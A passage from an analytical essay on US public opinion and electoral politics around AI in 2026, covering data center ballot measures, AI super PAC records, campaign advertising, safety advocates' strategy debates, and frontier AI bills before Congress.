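The clearest evidence came from ballot measures on data centers. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Lundry, who ran his own tracker, counts 46 wins for opponents in 47 contests, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

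The measures probably reached the ballot in places where people were already angry. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to force a vote on four rezonings, and about 80% voted to overturn them even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. These towns are therefore not a fair sample of the country. Still, opposition to data centers held up when people voted, unlike support for Washington State's carbon tax. The 73% is close to the 76% in the NBC exit poll who opposed a data center in their own community.

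These votes may not have been mainly about AI, because opposition to data centers depends heavily on where they are built. Location shouldn't matter much to people who mainly fear what AI systems might do. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement show the same pattern. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home.

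The reasons people give are mostly local as well. TrueDot's respondents worried most about higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Researchers at the University of Massachusetts let 1,000 adults give their reasons in their own words. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28% raised the environment and 15% raised quality-of-life concerns such as noise.

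Wider unease about AI plays some part. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued at the event Mills covered that it affects how people see data centers. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people in focus groups call them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. But Lundry's explanation fits the numbers better. People could vote down a data center that they expected to raise their power bill, which they could not do with the price of groceries.

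Yglesias was therefore mostly right about motives. His doubts about the backlash itself have held up less well, because the grievances, though local, were clearly a large political force by November.

In Lundry's breakdown, the side restricting data centers averaged 81% when voters gave an advisory opinion on whether they wanted them, and 78% on outright bans. It averaged only 51% on five measures that set up a procedure, such as a public vote on big developments, without mentioning data centers. The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects. Most proposals for frontier AI are also procedures, such as tests, audits and licences, so safety advocates can't infer broad support for them from large majorities against local data centers. Five small-town votes are weak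 evidence that procedures are less popular, though, and some voters may not have known that data centers were at stake.

### The super PACs' records

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

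Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It could cite South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive general-election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Earlier in the year, however, both networks had won nearly all their races. CNBC reported after the June primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two still to face voters, and that Public First had won every race but one. The two networks want different laws, so their records can't both mean that voters endorsed the sponsor's views. Both networks were good at picking favorites. In Texas, for example, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $1.26 million on two Trump-endorsed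 candidates whose races, as Transformer put it, "were never close".

The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

There is even less evidence by which to judge the AI networks. Matt Sledge of The Intercept analyzed campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes his findings and reports that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by then and still had $34 million in the bank.

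In the remaining close races, party makes it hard to tell whether AI affected the result. Democrats took both chambers of Congress, winning Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists reasons to expect a Democratic victory that are unrelated to AI: high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party. In such a year, a super PAC that backed Democrats could have chosen its policy at random and still had a good record.

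One way to avoid this problem is to compare candidates within the same party. If voters had rewarded support for AI safety, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better than those Leading the Future backed. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. That suggests party mattered more than either network's endorsement, though the number of races is small.

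A primary avoids the problem of party because all the candidates belong to the same one. In June, the candidates in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District included Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Micah Lasher. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Lasher.

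The result wasn't clearly a victory for the industry, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he supports a moratorium on data centers, which Bores does not. Dean Ball, who helped write the fairest poll on California's SB 1047, said it wouldn't be "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to Encode AI. A safety group outspent its opponents by nearly two to one and lost, but the race can't show whether Democratic voters care about AI safety, since both leading candidates offered it.

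### The defeated "boosters"

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looks at lawmakers' records instead of their donors. The magazine had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated on the day after the election, 13 were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. (For the Senate it gives "two of the five, or 60 percent", but two of five is 40%. The higher figure works only by adding Graham, whom the article lists for her donations from the industry.)

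The House count means little unless we know what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If 85% were, 15 losers drawn at random would include about 13 boosters, the number Newsweek found. If only half were, 13 or more would turn up by chance about once in 270 draws, and the result would be striking. Newsweek does not give the share, but it reports that Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centers, on the booster side of the scale, so a high share is plausible.

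The useful comparison is between AI boosters and skeptics in equally vulnerable seats. Even the right base rate would not show whether AI moved votes, because Republicans lose mostly in swing districts, and those who represent such districts may differ from their colleagues in many ways.

The same caution applies to a finding that favors the industry. Christian Britschgi notes in Reason that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that parties advertise most in difficult races, where candidates win by smaller margins anyway.

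### What the campaigns chose to advertise

The strongest evidence that AI mattered comes from advertising, which partly reflects the private campaign research that Yglesias trusts most. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its public messaging guidance for almost half of its key battleground races. Tech and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime.

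Republicans also seem to have seen data centers as a political risk. Lundry writes that an August memo from their Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, lost by about five points to Sherrod Brown, whose advertisements called Husted the face of data centers in the state. A super PAC backed by Trump also attacked Democrats over their own links to data centers.

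These advertisements had little to do with dangerous AI. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti invoked the state's past when she attacked Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman who later lost. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, quotes her as saying, "Big companies have come before, taken what they wanted." Other Democrats attacked tax breaks for developers. Hashim and colleagues did find one advertisement in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

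Political Bytes (2026) noted in February that advertisements from both networks of AI super PACs rarely mentioned AI and were about immigration and health care instead. One advertisement in Oregon, paid for with AI money, praised a congresswoman for standing up to big pharma, according to NewsTimes (2026). If strategists on either side had thought their position on AI regulation would win votes, they would presumably have advertised it.

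The advertising is good evidence that professionals thought data centers might move votes, but weaker evidence that they were right, since campaigns can misjudge voters too. In the last days of the campaign, staff disagreed about whether the issue was helping them. Britschgi cites a New York Post report in which operatives from both parties said that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and he notes that candidates had begun to drop the subject.

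### Small groups of intense voters

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, doesn't need AI to be a top issue. He says politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small part of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to abortion and gun safety, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have single-issue supporters who can swing an election.

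The argument is sound in principle, but the size of the effect depends on how many intense voters would otherwise have voted for the other side or stayed at home. Suppose AI decides the vote of 1% of the electorate, slightly more than the share who named AI or data centers as their most important issue in the NYT/Siena battleground poll. If all of them switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin moves by two points, enough to decide a close race but not Ohio's. If two-thirds of them would have voted Democratic anyway, the shift is only about 0.7 points. That kind of overlap is plausible because 80% of Democrats oppose a data center nearby in the CNBC poll, compared with 63% of all voters.

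Voters who put AI first also have to want the same thing. A candidate knows what a single-issue voter on abortion wants to hear, but voters who put AI first may be thinking of their jobs, their electricity bills or the end of the world. A law on frontier AI would satisfy only some of them.

Salience can rise quickly, though. Jain compares AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, when polls showed that ending Roe would be unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to raise AI's salience in the same way.

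## What advocates should do with public opinion

Most voters want AI regulated, but few choose candidates based on it, and safety advocates disagree about whether to try to make it a voting issue. Yglesias would save public campaigns for causes that voters clearly support. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, would keep the most technical questions away from public attention for as long as possible. Others want to build a mass movement around harms people already worry about, such as lost jobs, and include rules for frontier AI among its demands.

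### Yglesias's advice

In the interview Wiblin and Harris published, Yglesias said people should argue for the right thing, whether or not it polls well, and do it "as if you were trying to be persuasive". Heavy consumers of political commentary tend to insist on their views instead, and get impatient with politicians who won't say what they want to hear. But policy can change in many ways without a party leader announcing it during a campaign. Yglesias thinks the campaign route is good only when you are "really, really convinced that public opinion is behind you".

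Yglesias's example of a quieter route is the supervolcano under Yellowstone. NASA has looked at injecting water to cool the magma, and he would like the government to find out whether that could work. He would have congressional staff discuss putting some money for this research in the Interior Department's budget. He would also look for a Republican supporter, ideally from Wyoming, to give the idea bipartisan support.

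The supervolcano example is an imperfect guide to AI policy because no lobby opposes supervolcano research, and a small research grant can get through quietly when hardly anyone loses by it. Rules for frontier AI would constrain some of the world's richest companies. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. When the public isn't watching, the side with more lobbyists has the advantage. Yglesias's advice allows for a public fight, but only over something voters firmly support. AI regulation in general probably meets that standard by now, but no particular frontier bill clearly does.

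In 2022 safety advocates could hardly have used the quiet route anyway, because they had little to ask for. Yglesias told Wiblin that he had asked people worried about AI what they wanted him to say, and found their answers "fairly fuzzy". He could name things officials should do about pandemics and supervolcanoes, but not about AI. He also suspected that worrying about AI had become a way of belonging to a group. Wiblin largely agreed that the policy ideas were preliminary, and thought people held back from promoting them because they feared doing harm.

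Yglesias was complaining about vagueness, not accusing them of the pundit's fallacy. People who don't know what they want a politician to do can't believe that doing it would be popular. When he described people who look only for evidence that they are right, he added that he didn't think anyone at 80,000 Hours was "in that headspace", though Wiblin said that he himself sometimes was. The complaint is also out of date, because members of Congress have now written detailed bills. That makes the fallacy easier to commit, since an advocate can now tell a senator that a specific licensing bill would win votes.

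### Leicht's case for keeping quiet

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht worries more that voters will support the wrong kind of regulation than that they will oppose regulation. Leicht argues that once part of AI policy becomes a top political issue, it starts to depend on the national mood instead of on what AI is doing. Voters can't easily see AI's effects. The benefits show up mostly as slightly faster growth, and some of the worst risks, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, may give little warning. People will therefore blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause. Politicians will fit AI into the arguments they were already making, so a critic of big technology companies, such as Senator Josh Hawley, becomes a critic of AI labs.

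He accepts that public attention adds political force, and that large-scale redistribution after job losses, for example, could never pass without it. Attention also helps to block proposals. When Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, opponents ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree that they disliked the proposal. They agree much less about what a law should say.

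Leicht thinks a roughly right law on frontier AI may be worse than no law. Heavy-handed rules could lead companies to use their best models only inside their own labs, where the public has less influence over them. He wants safety advocates and industry to work out the rules for frontier AI before the issue gets big. He also suggests that both sides use their political spending to keep politicians talking about something else.

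Leicht's test case is an AI bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Safety advocates had courted Sanders, and Transformer reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, met him in February 2026. Leicht thinks the two politicians would have turned against AI anyway, because it suits their case against corporate power, but that the advocates got them there sooner and supplied some of the language. He calls the result "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". The bill had almost no chance of passing, and even sympathizers defended it as a way to send a message. He would rather advocates had first worked out what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose about AI and workers. He grants that people who think catastrophe is very likely may reasonably gamble on this approach.

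Leicht admits that delaying the public's say on AI is uncomfortable for a democrat. He answers that voters elect representatives to attempt solutions during their terms and can then judge the record. He wants to give officials until at least the next presidential election. This is a reasonable account of representative government, but it fits badly with his advice on political spending. Voters can judge a record only if somebody tells them about it, and candidates won't do so if their backers on both sides have steered them to other subjects.

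Advocates also ask why companies would compromise when the public isn't paying attention. Leicht replies that companies should fear that blocking modest rules now will lead advocates to turn to populists who want much harsher ones. That threat is weak unless a popular movement seems likely. Leicht's negotiators therefore need the noisy campaigners he would like to restrain, and he partly concedes this when he recommends using populism to force a compromise.

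### The case for a broad movement

Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First thinks Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and that whichever constituencies organize will shape it. He told Transformer that safety advocates can't match the industry's money and influence without allies who bring large numbers of people. The advocates don't have many people on their own; a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

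John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to reach the subject by "side roads". He would approach parents worried about chatbots, workers worried about their jobs and people with a data center going up behind the local school. McCoy calls these harms symptoms of a deeper problem, which he thinks is that a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power without any guardrails. People who fear losing control of AI have roughly the same worry.

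Leicht objects that such a movement becomes an "omnicause" that takes on everyone's grievances, and that legislators then act on the popular ones and leave out extinction. Transformer answers that extinction may need a coalition to get on the agenda at all, because it already ranks last among the public's AI worries in every demographic group, according to a 2025 Seismic poll. That is a good answer as far as votes are concerned, but Leicht thinks safety advocates have other things to lose, chiefly their credibility as experts. Sherman's career shows the risk. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

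Most allies won over on jobs, children and data centers would probably support frontier AI rules in a poll, but it is less clear whether they would work for those rules. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, argues that most people now fighting over AI are interested in how it affects beliefs and agendas they already had. For Sanders, she writes, AI is a new reason for single-payer health care or a tax on billionaires. Residents who stop a data center in their town have got what they wanted, and have no particular reason to then call their senator about model testing. The small-town votes in November also suggest this, since measures that only set up a procedure did much worse than outright bans.

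There is some evidence of solidarity in the other direction. In June 2026 Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act for its focus on catastrophic risk. But he opposed its plan to override state laws, partly because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection, ArcaMax reports. That looks like a safety group giving up something it wanted for the sake of its allies. It may not have been much of a sacrifice, because a specialist reached a similar verdict on legal grounds. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful on balance as written, because it overrode so many state laws. A better test of the coalition would be whether unions and parents' groups lobby for a testing bill that does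 nothing else for them.

### What politicians' silence means

Yglesias's advice depends on his rule that if no working politician will take up an idea, it probably polls badly. Research on politicians gives this rule mixed support.

For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2017), Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 state legislators and candidates in October 2014, asking what percentage of people in their districts would agree with various policies. They compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, thought their districts were more conservative than that survey showed.

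| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question people they suspect are in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians' guesses did track real differences between districts. Those in districts with more support for gun control usually knew that support was higher there, but greatly underestimated how much there was.

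*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 866 legislators in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, of whom 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. The exception was immigration, on which politicians in Canada and Germany thought voters were more liberal than the voters really were. Broockman and Skovron had suggested that American politicians overestimate conservatism because conservatives contact them more often. Pilet and colleagues found little sign of that in their four countries, except on pensions.

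Both studies treat surveys as the true measure of public opinion, which Yglesias would not. The politicians' average guess of 48% support for background checks is quite defensible, since it was close to the 50.4% that background checks won in Nevada, where polls had implied 86%. Perhaps politicians already allow for the support a popular idea loses during a campaign. But that can't be the whole explanation. Campaigns tend to pull lopsided opinion toward an even split, and politicians put support for an assault rifle ban at 39%, well below half, when the survey found 57%.

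Neither study included questions about AI, and it is hard to guess which way politicians would misjudge public opinion on it. They may underestimate support for regulation if they see it as a liberal cause, or overestimate support if they judge opinion by public meetings, where they may have heard from many opponents of data centers.

The events of 2026 suggest that advocates can read too much into politicians' silence on AI. Sun visited Washington in February and found policymakers mostly too paralyzed to act on AI. By late March they were scrambling to write an agenda. Public opinion changed far more slowly, shifting six points over most of a year in Navigator Research's polls, so politicians were probably not quiet in February because they believed voters opposed regulation.

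Yglesias's rule also doesn't distinguish between two reasons for staying silent about an idea. The idea may be unpopular, or it may be popular but not worth a candidate's advertising budget. Frontier AI rules look more like the second kind, which is a good reason for a senator to leave them out of a campaign but not to withhold a vote.

Advocates who think an official has misjudged the voters can try to show the official what voters think. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of the district, changed how legislators voted. Advocates can also mislead legislators this way, because the poll that changes a legislator's vote may be an advocacy poll.

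### The bills before Congress

Congress had many AI bills before the midterms but advanced few of them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was still lacking and President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

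*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that had appeared by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
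|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

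The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills fit Leicht's argument poorly. Hashim and colleagues think vague statements have given way to concrete text that deals with the risks, whereas Leicht might have expected vague or symbolic proposals after an election full of angry advertisements about data centers. The history of the FRONTIER Act fits his argument better. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the July version. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. The revised bill leaves stronger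 state laws alone, but Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally signed on. He and Trahan are still talking.

Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors have to start again, so a lack of progress in December means very little. Later failure wouldn't show that rules for frontier AI are unpopular either, because party leaders decide what gets a vote and Trump can veto a bill that most voters like.

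Passage would not show that the rules are popular, either. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Bullock traces their shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defense. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement was in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Officials had changed policy because a model alarmed them, without waiting for Congress or an election.

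Advocates would learn more from Yglesias's own test than from counting the bills passed. The test is whether a candidate in a close race campaigns on rules for frontier AI, does well and is copied by other candidates. Support from legislators in safe seats is much weaker evidence, because they risk little by being wrong about the voters.
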